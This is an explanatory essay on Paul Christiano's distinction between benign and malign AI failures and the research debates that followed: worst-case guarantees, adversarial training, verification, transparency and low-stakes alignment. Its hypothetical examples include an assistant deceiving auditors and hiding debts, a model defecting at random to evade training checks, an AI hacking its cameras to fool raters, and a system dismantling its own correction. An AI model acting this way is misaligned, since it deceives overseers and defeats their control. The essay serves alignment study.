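# Paul Christiano's distinction between benign and malign AI failures

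## What Christiano meant by benign and malign failures, 2016 to 2018

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, distinguished between benign and malign failures of powerful AI systems in a blog post of 1 February 2018 on techniques for improving the worst-case performance of machine learning systems. A failure is benign when the system performs badly in a situation it cannot handle, and malign when it remains competent but works toward a goal nobody intended. Christiano concentrated on malign failures and thought researchers might be able to rule them out entirely, which he did not think possible for benign ones.

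An AI assistant that pays a company's bills might receive an invoice with a comma where it expects a decimal point, and pay the supplier a hundred times the amount due. A second assistant, trained to keep the monthly accounts looking healthy, might delay payments until the accounts close, move debts to a subsidiary that no one checks, and give the auditor plausible explanations. The first assistant may well cost the company more money, but it only misread an invoice, while the second is skillfully pursuing a goal its owners never wanted.

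Developers train such systems on a range of inputs, each of which appears with a certain frequency. The inputs and their frequencies make up the training distribution. Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how badly it does on the worst possible input. A system that errs on one input in a million has excellent average-case performance, but over a billion requests it will make about a thousand errors, which may or may not be harmful. The problem gets worse when the inputs in use stop resembling the training inputs. Statistical theory provides good guarantees as long as both come from the same distribution. Those guarantees no longer hold once the two can be told apart, because two models can behave identically throughout training even if only one of them will handle the new inputs well.

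Christiano started from this gap. A powerful system that fails catastrophically might do irreversible damage before anyone can step in, so good average performance did not satisfy him. He wanted assurance that any remaining failures, including rare ones and ones on unfamiliar inputs, would never be too bad. He thought the difficulty of getting that assurance was among the most likely reasons why "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning systems built with roughly the machine learning methods of the day, might turn out to be impossible.

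The overseer here is the person, possibly aided by AI, who judges a system's behavior and supplies its training signal. A corrigible system is disposed to let its overseers correct, retrain or stop it, and to help them do so. Other writers had often discussed corrigibility in terms of respecting an off-switch. Christiano used the word as broadly as he could, also including helping people clarify their preferences and stay in effective control of their resources.

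### From catastrophes to malign agents

Christiano was working on worst cases before he divided failures into two kinds. On 28 May 2016, he described a problem he called "learning with catastrophes". He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody would accept it happening even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

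In Christiano's model, an agent acts over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developers can show any transcript to an oracle, which marks it as catastrophic or not. For a weak system, the oracle could be a human, such as a quality-assurance analyst. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human, so for such a system he wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI more competent than the system in training. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has any contact with the world. Once it has contact, the agent has no time to consult anyone about an action, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as immediate failure.

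In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and the usual aim is to collect as much reward as the best policy (rule for choosing actions) in some class. Christiano weakened this aim slightly, asking the learner to do as well as the best policy in the class among those that never make a catastrophic decision. He therefore measured an algorithm by two numbers, the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if no catastrophe happens. A high reward cannot make up for a risk of catastrophe.

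The problem is easy to solve with unlimited computing power. Before each episode, the developers can run the agent in every possible environment. Whenever they find a catastrophic transcript, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. If the learner is competent, this process ends after at most about as many corrections as it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy. But the search through environments grows exponentially, so Christiano suggested replacing it with a second AI that learns to provoke catastrophes, which is a form of adversarial training.

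The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent's observations were plausible, so that people had a right to expect the agent to handle them, and the agent made a catastrophically bad decision. The model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever nature does. A later commenter on the post pointed out that an oracle that judged by outcomes alone, rather than by the agent's decisions, would break this assumption, because some possible environment could cause a disaster regardless of what the agent did. The same commenter wondered whether developers needed to aim at avoiding catastrophes at all, since even a corrigible agent of low capability would know enough to avoid them in practice.

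Under the 2016 model, the goal is therefore to eliminate a kind of choice, whatever its cause. The speeding car would count as a catastrophe whether its vision system had misread the road or its planner had come to value early arrival above everything else.

By about the following year, Christiano had terms for that difference, although he first applied them to agents and policies. In a discussion of how his research program differed from that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, he wrote that malign just means "actively optimizing for something bad". The discussion probably dates from early 2017, since MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions a post on why the institute's researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions. He added that avoiding malign AI would leave other problems unsolved, including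 "blowing up the world due to insufficient competence". When the computer engineer Wei Dai asked him about an AI that lets a manipulative message from another AI reach its user, Christiano counted that AI as benign. He replied that a window is also benign, but it won't protect anyone from a sight that drives them crazy. He treated how well a benign AI does in a conflict as a separate question.

In a discussion of how to build a reliable AI out of less reliable copies, Christiano insisted that a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs, so the word was a worst-case notion from early on. A benign agent in this sense can make any number of mistakes, as long as it is never working toward something bad. He said his research still had to find out whether "benign" made sense as an abstraction at all.

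### The definitions of February 2018

In the 2018 post, Christiano applied "benign" and "malign" to failures, having earlier applied them to agents. He defined a benign failure as poor performance by a system that has met something new and has no idea what to do about it. Such a system may behave erratically, as with the misread comma, but nothing in it aims at the bad result.

A benign failure may also serve an external attacker. If a fraudster hears about the comma and starts sending the company invoices written to exploit it, the company will steadily pay someone who planned for it. The failure is still benign, because the intelligence behind the harm belongs to the fraudster. Christiano compared the effect of benign failures to that of physical or cybersecurity vulnerabilities. He wrote that they create an opportunity for destructive conflict but "don't systematically disfavor human values".

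In a malign failure, the system continues to behave competently and "applies its intelligence in the service of an unintended goal". Both conditions matter, because a system with a bad goal and no skill would mostly flounder, while a skilled system with the intended goal is the desired outcome. Competence and an unintended goal together produce failures that systematically favor whatever AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, to the detriment of human values.

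A common paraphrase describes the malign system as "optimizing against the overseer", or against people in general. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a typical example, in which ten smart people search an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps and the AI probably finds a way to do something bad that they miss. Christiano's wording is broader, because it refers to an unintended goal and does not require the system to have an opponent in view. The second bill-paying assistant would be failing malignly even if no auditor ever came. An unintended goal does often lead to conflict with the overseer, since an overseer who notices it will want to stop it. Christiano and the MIRI researchers seem to have agreed that highly advanced agents would by default gather resources and deceive their operators. But a developer who tests only for deception or sabotage could miss a malign failure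 that has not yet brought the system into conflict with anyone.

The paraphrase can also make a benign failure look malign. The fraudster with his invoices is optimizing against the company and using the company's own AI to do it, but by Christiano's definitions that AI's failure is still benign.

### Why malign failures came first

Christiano called benign failures important and granted that they could pose an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, when they coincide with high stakes. He compared this to the risk from human incompetence. An early-warning system with no goal of its own might start a nuclear war by mistaking a flock of geese for incoming missiles, but only if nuclear weapons already exist. On this view, a benign failure threatens humanity only in combination with another danger, which people can work on separately, for instance by keeping unproven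 systems away from launch decisions. A competent system with the wrong goal can seek out dangerous tools or build them, so Christiano described malign failures as an existential risk independent of any other destructive technology or dangerous situation.

Christiano also cared about the direction of the harm. Erratic errors push in different directions, as when one assistant overpays a supplier and another underpays. Even attackers who exploit these errors mostly shift resources from some people to others, with some destruction. But if many systems fail malignly and drift toward similar goals when they do, the harms accumulate and move the world further from what people value.

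This part of the case is weaker when the attacker is itself an AI with an unintended goal. The attacker's malign failure then does harm through a benign flaw in another system, and the loss to human values is as systematic as before. Christiano had allowed for this possibility by setting aside the question of how a benign AI fares in conflict, but he did not address it in 2018.

Christiano's remaining reasons for prioritizing malign failures concern what researchers could hope to achieve. He wrote that malign failures seem less likely than benign ones, and that it may be possible to avoid them even in the worst case. The first point is a better reason for hope than for priority, since a rarer danger deserves less attention, other things being equal. If systems rarely pursue a wrong goal competently, removing every instance of this should be less work than removing every mistake. Christiano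 gave no estimate of how likely either kind of failure was.

Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He didn't argue for this, but an argument is easy to supply. Any system with limited knowledge will eventually face a situation it can't handle, so a system without benign failures would have to be able to handle everything. Refraining from pursuing the wrong goal requires much less ability, just as a bookkeeper can be honest about an invoice she cannot read. The 2016 model makes the same point more precisely, because it assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript. If the oracle marks only malign failures, a system that does nothing already meets that condition, and the remaining question is how much useful work a system can do while still meeting it. If the oracle marks every disastrous mistake, there may be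 no such policy.

Christiano said the narrower focus was important to his guarded optimism. He presented the post as the view of an outsider who did not work on the techniques he listed for ruling out malign failures (adversarial training, verification and transparency). He concluded that making machine learning work in the worst case is hard, even for someone who cares only about malign failures and has an overseer able to recognize them. If researchers could not do it, he thought the feasibility of aligned machine learning would be in serious doubt.

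### The case of predicted preferences

Christiano acknowledged that the line between the two kinds is "not always crisp" and gave an example of a difficult case. Suppose that developers build an AI that predicts a person's preferences and then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies its predictions. Like any statistical model, the predictor makes small errors. Taken alone, these errors are as benign as the misread comma.

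The search changes the character of the predictor's errors. If U(s) is how good a strategy s really is by the person's own standards, and e(s) is the predictor's error, then the prediction is Û(s) = U(s) + e(s). The AI chooses the strategy with the highest Û(s), which may be high because the strategy is good or because the predictor badly overrates it. The more strategies the search covers, the more chances there are for an overrated one to be chosen.

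An example with invented numbers shows how a predictor can be almost flawless on typical strategies and still lead the system that relies on it to choose the worst one. Suppose there are a million strategies, and the predictor scores all but one of them exactly. The best of the correctly scored strategies is worth 100 to the person. The remaining strategy is a disaster, but the predictor scores it at 150. A random draw would pick the disaster one time in a million, while the search picks it every time because it has the highest score.

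That system also fits the definition of a malign failure. It is competent, since it searches well, and its goal of satisfying the predicted preferences differs from the goal its developers intended, although nobody gave it a hostile motive. Christiano wrote that guessing the preferences even a little wrong creates an "adversarial optimizer", which has an incentive to use its intelligence for a purpose at odds with what the person really wants. He conceded that incompetence does systematically disfavor human values in a design of this kind.

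He had encountered the same structure before. In the exchange with Wei Dai, he considered an AI that models how people judge translations and then outputs the one with the best predicted score. He thought this might be an "insurmountable obstruction" to his most ambitious aim, a general recipe for turning the products of AI research into benign systems with little overhead. In an essay on making AI systems harder to attack, he warned that optimizing aggressively for a person's approval will probably lead to cases where that person's judgment is unreasonable.

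To avoid this problem, Christiano proposed aiming for corrigible behavior instead of optimal behavior. An AI that searches for the optimal strategy treats its estimate of someone's preferences as final, so every error in the estimate becomes part of its goal. A corrigible AI with the same faulty estimate would let the person stop it and would help them revise the estimate. The error could still do harm, but the person could correct it. Christiano argued elsewhere that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time, so developers can aim for a "broad basin" of acceptable outcomes instead of a narrow target. If he was right, a slightly wrong estimate would be clearly distinct from a goal opposed to the person's own, because only an AI with an opposed goal would interfere with correction.

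Christiano called this hope highly speculative. In his essay on attacks, he observed that an agent trained to imitate people or win their approval seems to inherit the flaws in their judgment. The original difficulty could therefore return, with the overseer's ratings in place of the predicted preferences, if developers produced a "corrigible" AI by searching for whatever behavior an overseer rates as most corrigible.

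## Why he thought malign failures could be ruled out, 2018 to 2021

A long record of good behavior is weak evidence that a system will never do anything disastrous. Evan Hubinger, who did research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, worked out how weak in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Suppose a model has the same unknown probability p of behaving acceptably at every step, independently of the other steps, and has behaved acceptably in all n steps of its training. Hubinger started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable steps, the probability density of p is (n+1)pⁿ, which bunches up near 1. The next m steps are all acceptable with probability pᵐ, and averaging this over the density gives (n+1)/(m+n+1). The chance of at least one unacceptable act in m steps of deployment is therefore:

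m/(m+n+1)

After a million training steps without an unacceptable act, a model has about a 1% chance of acting unacceptably at least once in 10,000 steps of deployment, and about a 50% chance in a million steps.

Hubinger called the uniform prior conservative because unacceptable acts may be much rarer than it assumes. But the formula is too optimistic in assuming that deployment resembles training. A model might misbehave only on inputs its testers cannot produce, in which case they would learn almost nothing from its clean record.

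The formula also gives almost the same result whether a model misbehaves by accident or on purpose. Hubinger considered a model that wants to misbehave at least once in deployment but cannot tell deployment from training. It therefore misbehaves at random, at the rate that gives it the best chance of getting through training without misbehaving and then misbehaving in deployment. Its chance of misbehaving in deployment is m/(m+n), almost exactly the same as for a model that is merely unreliable.

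Continuing to train after release does not solve the problem, because the steps that matter are those where an unacceptable act cannot be undone. It does help if lasting harm requires more than one such act. If it requires two, a 1% risk falls to roughly one in 10,000.

### An easier property

Christiano proposed to get around these numbers by requiring less of the model. In exchanges with skeptics of his research agenda, he compared malign failures with adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. He guessed that a network must be larger to label every altered image correctly than to label most of them correctly, because it must match a complicated boundary everywhere. To avoid malign failure, the model only has to refrain, on every input, from actions "well-optimized to break the training process". He thought that a large space of models meets this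 requirement, and that developers could keep improving performance within it.

He also expected the demand to leave room for a wide safety margin. No bill-paying assistant can be guaranteed to read every invoice correctly, but one could always refuse to move debts between subsidiaries, even when the move would be legitimate. It would lose a little usefulness but stay far from the behavior its owners fear. Christiano hoped that such margins would add little overhead and that training could produce them. He framed the first hope as a question of how much bigger a model has to be to behave corrigibly on all inputs as well as do its job.

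One commenter expected a discouraging answer, comparing learning corrigibility to learning that 51 is prime while staying good at everything else. That is hard because the false belief conflicts with so much of what a capable model knows. Another commenter doubted that developers could treat catastrophe avoidance as a separate problem if they wanted help with something as large as preventing nuclear war, since many small decisions might go wrong in the same direction without any one of them looking catastrophic. Christiano replied that he was trying to avoid the failures he regarded as alignment failures, and did not expect to secure the best possible policy. His reply is consistent with his narrow target, but it leaves the problem of correlated honest errors unsolved.

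### Adversarial training and verification

The 2018 post lists three techniques for ruling out malign failures, and Christiano thought all of them were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model being trained. He hoped to get such an overseer through amplification, in which an overseer becomes more capable by calling on many copies of an AI assistant. This overseer could plausibly recognize a malign failure from an input and the model's output. The remaining task for researchers would be to produce a model whose outputs, on every possible input, pass this overseer's check for catastrophes. Christiano suspected that researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured the model as much smarter than the people checking it.

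The obstacle to adversarial training is that the adversary, the second AI that tries to provoke failures, will miss some of them. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. At that rate, the tenth failure takes about 17 minutes to find, the thirtieth 34 years and the fortieth nearly 35,000 years. But the world is far more complex than any training procedure, so the fortieth may occur there without an adversary to provoke it.

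He therefore looked for ways to give the adversary an advantage that the world lacks. Developers could let it examine the model's internals or set some of the internal values directly, though with too much freedom it could make any model fail. They could also amplify the adversary, or count it as successful if it merely produced a suspicious train of thought in the model. He wrote in a later discussion that a problematic input, if one exists, needs to be much more likely to turn up in adversarial training than in deployment.

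Amplification seems to raise a circularity here. A commenter pointed out that the amplified overseer is itself guaranteed to do well only on average, so it might do well on most models but miss the malign inputs of the one that matters. Christiano answered that the overseer would repeatedly face the same task of finding an input on which the *current* model behaves malignly. That task would be perhaps half of its workload, so the overseer could not do it badly and still perform well on average. Average-case competence in the search could therefore support a worst-case claim about the model, provided the search is within the overseer's abilities. If it is not, Christiano saw little hope for the approach.

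Verification is meant to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. Christiano saw two obstacles. Proving anything about a model complex enough to be interesting is extremely hard, and nobody knows how to write down what to prove. The easy property helps with the first obstacle, since developers could train the model to be easy to verify and would only have to prove something it satisfies by a margin.

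He had three partial answers to the second. First, a model of the overseer could serve as the specification, and it could be slow and careful because it would not have to run in deployment. Second, with amplification, developers who trusted a model of the first, weak overseer could use it to build a trusted model of the next overseer, and so on. The third answer needs no written specification. The most direct certificate would list all possible inputs and show that the model behaves acceptably on each one, but such a list is exponentially long. Christiano suggested letting the adversary use attacks that are not real inputs, for example a whole range of values treated as one input. If the model behaves acceptably on these, it does so on every real input they contain, and the certificate can be much shorter.

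Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019), thought all of this would be hard to do at scale. He could imagine an adversary with enough extra information finding every failure, but he couldn't imagine a strong argument that it had found them all. He thought verification would fail without a specification unless other methods made up for the lack of one. In the comments, he also objected that verification techniques usually assume fast, unlimited access to a specification, whereas consulting an amplified overseer uses a lot of resources. He added that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries than training does.

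Christiano replied that this depends on the property. If the property is easy enough to satisfy that any given model has a similar model that satisfies it, and the task itself uses nearly all of the model's capacity, verification may add little overhead. Shah agreed that the overhead was not a clear obstruction. Neither had an example of a capable model with such a certificate, so they established only that the idea was not hopeless in principle.

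### Looking where the model is intelligent

Christiano's most distinctive argument depends on the difference between benign and malign failures. It concerns transparency, the attempt to look inside a model and understand how it reaches its outputs.

1. A malign failure is competent, so when one happens some part of the model must be doing intelligent work.
2. What makes the model intelligent is gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters in small steps to improve its results on the training data. A part that never, or almost never, does anything on those data gets no such improvement.
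3. The intelligence behind a malign failure must therefore come from machinery that also runs during training, and that behaves badly only under different conditions.
4. Inspectors can look for that machinery while the model works on actual training data, and do not have to analyze everything the model might conceivably compute.

An assistant that hides debts from an auditor has to use what it learned about accounts and auditors from ordinary bookkeeping. An assistant can misread a comma without any such skill. That error may come from a part of the model that training hardly affected, and an inspector may find no sign of it beforehand.

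Christiano also thought that a model that would fail malignly under some conditions must, in some sense, be checking for those conditions during training. He illustrated this with a scenario he admitted was exotic, in which aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After testing the humans' behavior, the aliens might be convinced that the humans will always solve the problems they are given. But if the aliens looked inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they believe they will die otherwise.

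Shah objected that the argument assumes AI systems generalize poorly beyond their training data. He had some sympathy for that assumption but little confidence in it, especially for a general intelligence. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this, and that a model may be brilliant in situations it never met in training. He claimed only that any brilliant part of the model must have been doing something in training, because the pressure to perform well there is the only mechanism that makes the model intelligent. Shah accepted the clarification and attributed his reading to a sentence in the post that seemed to limit intelligent behavior to the training distribution. He still thought transparency would add safety without guaranteeing it, since nobody could be sure that the tools would show every failure in a form people understand.

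There is a gap between the third step and the fourth. A general ability to plan would run constantly in training, so inspectors could hardly miss it. But the component that would redirect that ability toward an unintended goal might be small and simple, and the argument about intelligence does not apply to a component that needs no intelligence. To cover such a component, Christiano has to rely on his more tentative suggestion that the model tests for the relevant conditions during training. He warned that the whole discussion was "extremely subtle" and easy to get wrong.

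In another discussion, a commenter described a model that spends 99% of its thinking on being helpful and a well-hidden 1% on watching for a chance to defect. Christiano answered that inspectors would need tools strong enough to give them a very good chance of noticing a catastrophically dangerous thought, and that if the model tried to hide its reasoning, they could look for the concealment. He denied that they would need to understand the model completely, and thought nobody had shown that they would.

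Developers who find a malign failure may be tempted to remove it by synthesizing situations that provoke it and training on them. After many rounds, the inspectors might find nothing more. But this process removes failures the inspectors can understand while selecting for ones they cannot. Christiano wanted developers to do this only if they had great faith in their methods. If they had any doubts, he thought they should treat a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

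### Acceptable behavior and pseudo-inputs

In "Worst-case guarantees", his 2019 update of the post, Christiano replaced "malign" with "unacceptable". As Hubinger quotes him, a standard of acceptable behavior has to meet two conditions. The first is that developers can be satisfied with a model that always meets the standard and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring the model to always meet the standard "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder".

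An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. Hubinger suggested that the standard might include corrigibility, non-deception or myopia (not caring about consequences beyond the immediate task). The change of word moves the definition away from the cause of a failure, because calling a failure malign requires a claim about the model's competence and its goal, while any standard that meets the two conditions can define what is acceptable.

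However, a stricter standard makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. If an early-warning system mistakes geese for missiles, the error may be an honest mistake, but no one would be satisfied with the system just because its average reward was high. Hubinger hoped that developers could stay competitive while using advanced machine learning only where it is clear what counts as acceptable.

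Hubinger thought that rewarding acceptable behavior during training was not enough, partly because it gives only an average-case guarantee. He was also concerned with inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model pursue the objective its training rewards. A model's planning skill might carry over to new situations while its objective does not, and the model would then competently pursue the wrong goal. This is close to Christiano's idea of a malign failure, and Hubinger also described how one could arise.

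Some future situations are impossible to construct in full detail for adversarial training, so Christiano proposed that the adversary submit a description of a situation, which he called a pseudo-input. The overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in a situation that fits the description. Christiano wanted it to remain easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which it doesn't, if one exists. The adversary could submit "an input that contains X", but not a description of whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone, because that description assumes the failure and no model could pass.

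Hubinger preferred to allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. If α is a description, his estimate of the risk in deployment is the largest value, over all available descriptions, of:

P(α is true of the input) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α)

If a description fits one input in a thousand and the model misbehaves on 2% of those, the description contributes a risk of one in 50,000. A description that guarantees misbehavior but fits one input in a trillion contributes almost nothing, so developers no longer have to ban it. But the estimate can be too low when no single description covers all the inputs on which the model misbehaves.

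Hubinger proposed getting these probabilities from an amplified version of the model itself, which should have at least the model's own knowledge. Amplifying an unacceptable model could produce an untrustworthy overseer, so he considered using an older version that developers already trusted. The overseer would also start out uncertain and stay uncertain about any model whose workings it could not see, so opaque models would fail by default. But there would have to be a reasonably easy-to-find model that was competitive and transparent enough to be shown acceptable. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition and thought the proposal had little chance of working without suitable transparency methods.

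Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, have since taken up the same problem. They want to estimate from a model's learned algorithm how often it would fail catastrophically, even if it has never done so in testing, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

### Egregious misalignment and low stakes

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described his target as egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives him and resists his attempts to correct its behavior. Like his 2018 definition of malign failure, this one involves a competent system, but it excludes systems that competently pursue an unintended goal without deceiving or resisting anyone. For example, a bill-paying assistant that delays payments to make the monthly accounts look better, and stops when told to, would fail malignly under the 2018 definition but would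 not be egregiously misaligned.

In 2018 "worst case" referred to the worst input a model could meet, but in 2021 Christiano also used it for the worst plausible facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalize. He wanted a training method that would work even if those facts were true. He would propose an algorithm and then try to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. One such algorithm trains an AI to predict what its cameras will show and to search for plans whose predicted videos people rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that covertly gathers resources and hacks the cameras, so the raters see a convincing fiction that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejected the algorithm because the story was plausible.

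Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%, and said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". These included his sense that he had made progress over ten years and that egregious misalignment is a strange enough outcome to be avoidable. Even if he found such a strategy, he did not expect to prove it safe. He expected at best some convincing arguments and a record of people trying for years and failing to find a plausible failure story.

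In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano divided the alignment problem by the situation in which an AI works. He called a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the AI's average behavior over a long period matters. The period has to be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from people. If they try, further training changes their behavior before anything irreversible happens. Developers in such a setting need a good objective to train on, and can correct lapses as they appear. BlueDot Impact's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2024), a recording of the essay, opens with Christiano's explanation that he was working on finding a good objective, not on making models pursue it robustly.

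High-stakes settings are those in which a few decisions can do irreversible damage. The split between low and high stakes keeps Christiano's original concern with such damage but drops the question of what caused the failure. A single honest mistake may be intolerable in a high-stakes setting, even though a few malign acts are tolerable when stakes are low. A malign system might raise the stakes itself, for example by seizing control of its own training, but Christiano defined the low-stakes setting to exclude that possibility. He said in the comments that the low-stakes assumption describes the problem developers face, and that if their algorithm introduces high stakes of its own, they have to deal with the result.

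AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) includes a similar division between "scalable oversight" and "catastrophe minimization". Ziegler's project belonged to the second part and used descriptions of injuries in generated text as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

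## Whether honest mistakes can be set aside: the dispute from 2017 on

Critics challenged Christiano's focus on malign failures. Some argued that a well-meaning AI could still ruin the future through mistakes. Others argued that mistakes and wrong goals would not stay separate once capable systems started searching for each other's weak points.

### Well-meaning AI and human values

Christiano told Wei Dai that a window is benign too, conceding that a benign AI may let something harmful through. Wei Dai's worry went beyond a single manipulative message. He thought an AI could not count as benign if it led its user to false philosophical conclusions, especially about the user's own values, whether through its own arguments or by passing on another AI's. Christiano answered that a benign AI would follow the user's preferences about how to deliberate and try to preserve the option of deliberating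 later. People might still deliberate badly, as they might without AI.

He also tried to put a limit on how much the disagreement could matter. Let P₁ be the probability that humanity learns to coordinate well before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without technical control. Let P₂ be the probability that it does so before the next hurdle, which might be a destructive technology or a grave philosophical error. If there is no next hurdle, solving the control problem is worth 1 − P₁, measured as a share of the future. If there is one, it is worth only P₂ − P₁, because the solution helps only if humanity coordinates in the time it gains. The second value as a fraction of the first is:

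(P₂ − P₁)/(1 − P₁)

This is the probability that humanity coordinates before the next hurdle, given that it failed to do so before AI. Christiano thought it was at least one half, so hard philosophical problems could reduce the value of his research program by at most half. With P₁ at 0.2 and P₂ at 0.6, for instance, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

Wei Dai thought one half was far too high for P₂. A destructive technology threatens almost every AI, whatever its goals, so they have a reason to help prevent it. But a hard philosophical question slows down only the AIs that wait for humans to answer it. AIs with other goals would gain from the delay and would not join a pact to wait. This is a good reason to lower P₂, but it applies only if malign systems exist to exploit the delay. That condition is also a reason to prevent malign failures first.

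The argument resumed in 2018, after Christiano proposed a narrow definition of alignment, now often called intent alignment. Under this definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is aligned but mistaken. An aligned AI could also build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano preferred this definition partly because broader ones included many problems he considered "much less urgent".

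Rohin Shah read the definition as dividing the task of building good AI into motivation and competence. He liked the division because it isolated the main urgent problem. An AI that tries to do what people want will still make mistakes, but he thought such an AI was much less likely to cause human extinction.

Wei Dai agreed that the division might be useful but denied that all the urgent problems were problems of motivation. He compared human values to a machine learning model that works only on familiar inputs. A well-meaning AI looking for ways to improve people's lives would in effect be searching for inputs on which their values break down. It might give people power faster than they could develop morally, or offer them pleasures they could not resist. It might also sincerely produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

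Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Wei Dai replied that people cannot say which actions are high-impact or irreversible without some idea of what matters, so the AI would need to partly understand what matters before it could wait safely. Shah was less hopeful about defending people against manipulation by other AIs, because the AI would need great competence and have no time to acquire it, but he considered that problem further away.

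Christiano then conceded that he should not have written the passage about urgency. He thought it was bad to use a definition to settle research priorities, and did not find it obvious that alignment was more important than the problems he had excluded. He still wanted a separate term for alignment, so that people could compare it with those problems.

Wei Dai's objection therefore refuted the ranking but not the distinction, since the AI in each of his examples fails benignly by Christiano's definitions. But the examples count against Christiano's claim that benign failures do not systematically disfavor human values, because an AI that wears down people's judgment damages the values themselves. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, admits that an assistant might accidentally talk its user into terrorism while thinking only in ways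 the user approves of. It answers that a very capable human assistant might do the same, though that comparison is weakest for an AI that advises millions of people at once.

### Odd errors under powerful optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that training could produce the kind of safe behavior Christiano wanted. He argued that gradient descent leaves "weird squiggles" in whatever a system learns. These are inputs that look typical of the training distribution but make the system behave in ways its developers did not intend. Adversarial examples expose such errors in image classifiers, and he did not expect any realistic increase in computing power to remove them.

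A powerful system would also run into its own squiggles. Any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random output, and may be unusual in other ways. A system that searches hard for such outputs keeps reaching cases where its training is least reliable. Yudkowsky thought that training for a property produces something that mostly conforms to it, and that Christiano tended to assume it produces the property itself.

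He thought that using each AI to help train the next would make matters worse, because an AI with quirks of its own would not judge its successor neutrally, whereas gradient descent has no preferences about what it produces. He also thought the first AI in the chain would already have to be dangerously capable. By analogy, he said a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

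Christiano replied that developers would train the system on the strange inputs it generates, and retrain it as those inputs changed, rather than train it only on ordinary inputs before deploying it on strange ones. He thought the evidence was consistent with neural networks achieving what learning theorists call a regret bound. Regret is the number of extra errors a learner makes compared with the best model it could have used from the start, and under a useful bound it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If regret grew with the square root of that number, a system would make about 100 avoidable errors in its first 10,000 decisions (1%) and about 1,000 in its first million (0.1%).

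The total would still rise, and retraining only works if the errors leave the means of retraining intact. Christiano said the harder case was a system that, in its rare failures, decides to dismantle whatever was supposed to correct it. For that case he fell back on his hope for an easy property with a wide safety margin, which developers could train for separately.

His reply deals well with ordinary squiggles, which do some harm each time but get rarer. It doesn't settle whether the easy property would have squiggles of its own. A capable system might find a single gap, and that might be enough. Christiano put the chance that alignment methods would scale up without much continuing work at more than one in three. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that they would not. He compared his hope to a cryptographic library, which takes effort to get right but then needs only larger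 security settings as computers get faster.

### Small errors that add up

The objection that catastrophe avoidance cannot be separated from the rest of a large task probably came from Jessica Taylor, who had earlier described the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI. The objection depends on whether a system's many small errors are independent. If they are, developers can use voting to reduce them. Suppose five copies of a system each have a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy.

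The objection also had a mathematical form. Let π be the system's policy, which assigns actions to observations. Christiano's approach amounts to training the system to maximize:

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o))

The formula subtracts the system's worst catastrophe score from its average performance. In the first term, f is the score for the action a that the system takes after observation o, and E is the average of this score over the observations the system is likely to encounter. In the second term, c is a score for how catastrophic the system's behavior is on a given observation, and the maximum is taken over all possible observations.

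This formula may not capture what people care about, because the value of one decision often depends on others. If one wrong character has already crashed a computer program, a second does no further harm. Two copies of an AI that have to meet may each choose a good place and still fail because they chose different ones. An average over separate decisions does not reflect whether they agree, and no single choice is catastrophic. The commenter saw no good argument that developers could always find scores f and c that would lead to a policy nearly as good as the best one.

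Christiano answered that developers could score each decision by the difference it makes, given how the system currently behaves. He admitted that this can leave a system stuck. If success requires getting three things right and the system gets all three wrong, fixing one doesn't change the result. He left it to the overseer to decide whether to penalize the first mistake anyway in such cases. He also narrowed the purpose of the catastrophe term. A decision that matters a million times as much as a typical one needs a million times the weight in the average, and he wanted the term to keep such weights from becoming too large, though he said it could not do so in every case.

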